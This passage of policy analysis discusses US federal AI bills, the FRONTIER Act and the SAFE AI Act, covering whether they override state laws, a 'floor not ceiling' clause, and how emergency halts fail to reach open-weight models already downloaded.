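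Whether a federal AI law should override state laws is almost purely a question of values, and no finding about uplift would settle it. The question has already affected who supports which bill. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The bill's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined it. He may have had other reasons, and Trahan says they are still talking.

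The SAFE AI Act's sponsors seem to have found a clause that both sides can support for different reasons. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," so that states can adopt stronger protections. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, likes that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Unlike the emergency clause in the French law, this one is substantive, because states could use it to pass stricter rules. But Maloy is only one Republican, and supporters of open models may prefer one regulator to fifty possible ones.

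Some of the SAFE AI Act's most important effects depend on facts that neither camp disputes. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A halt works on a model that a company runs on its own computers, but not on weights that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best about a year before most of the Act could take effect, even if Congress passed it tomorrow.
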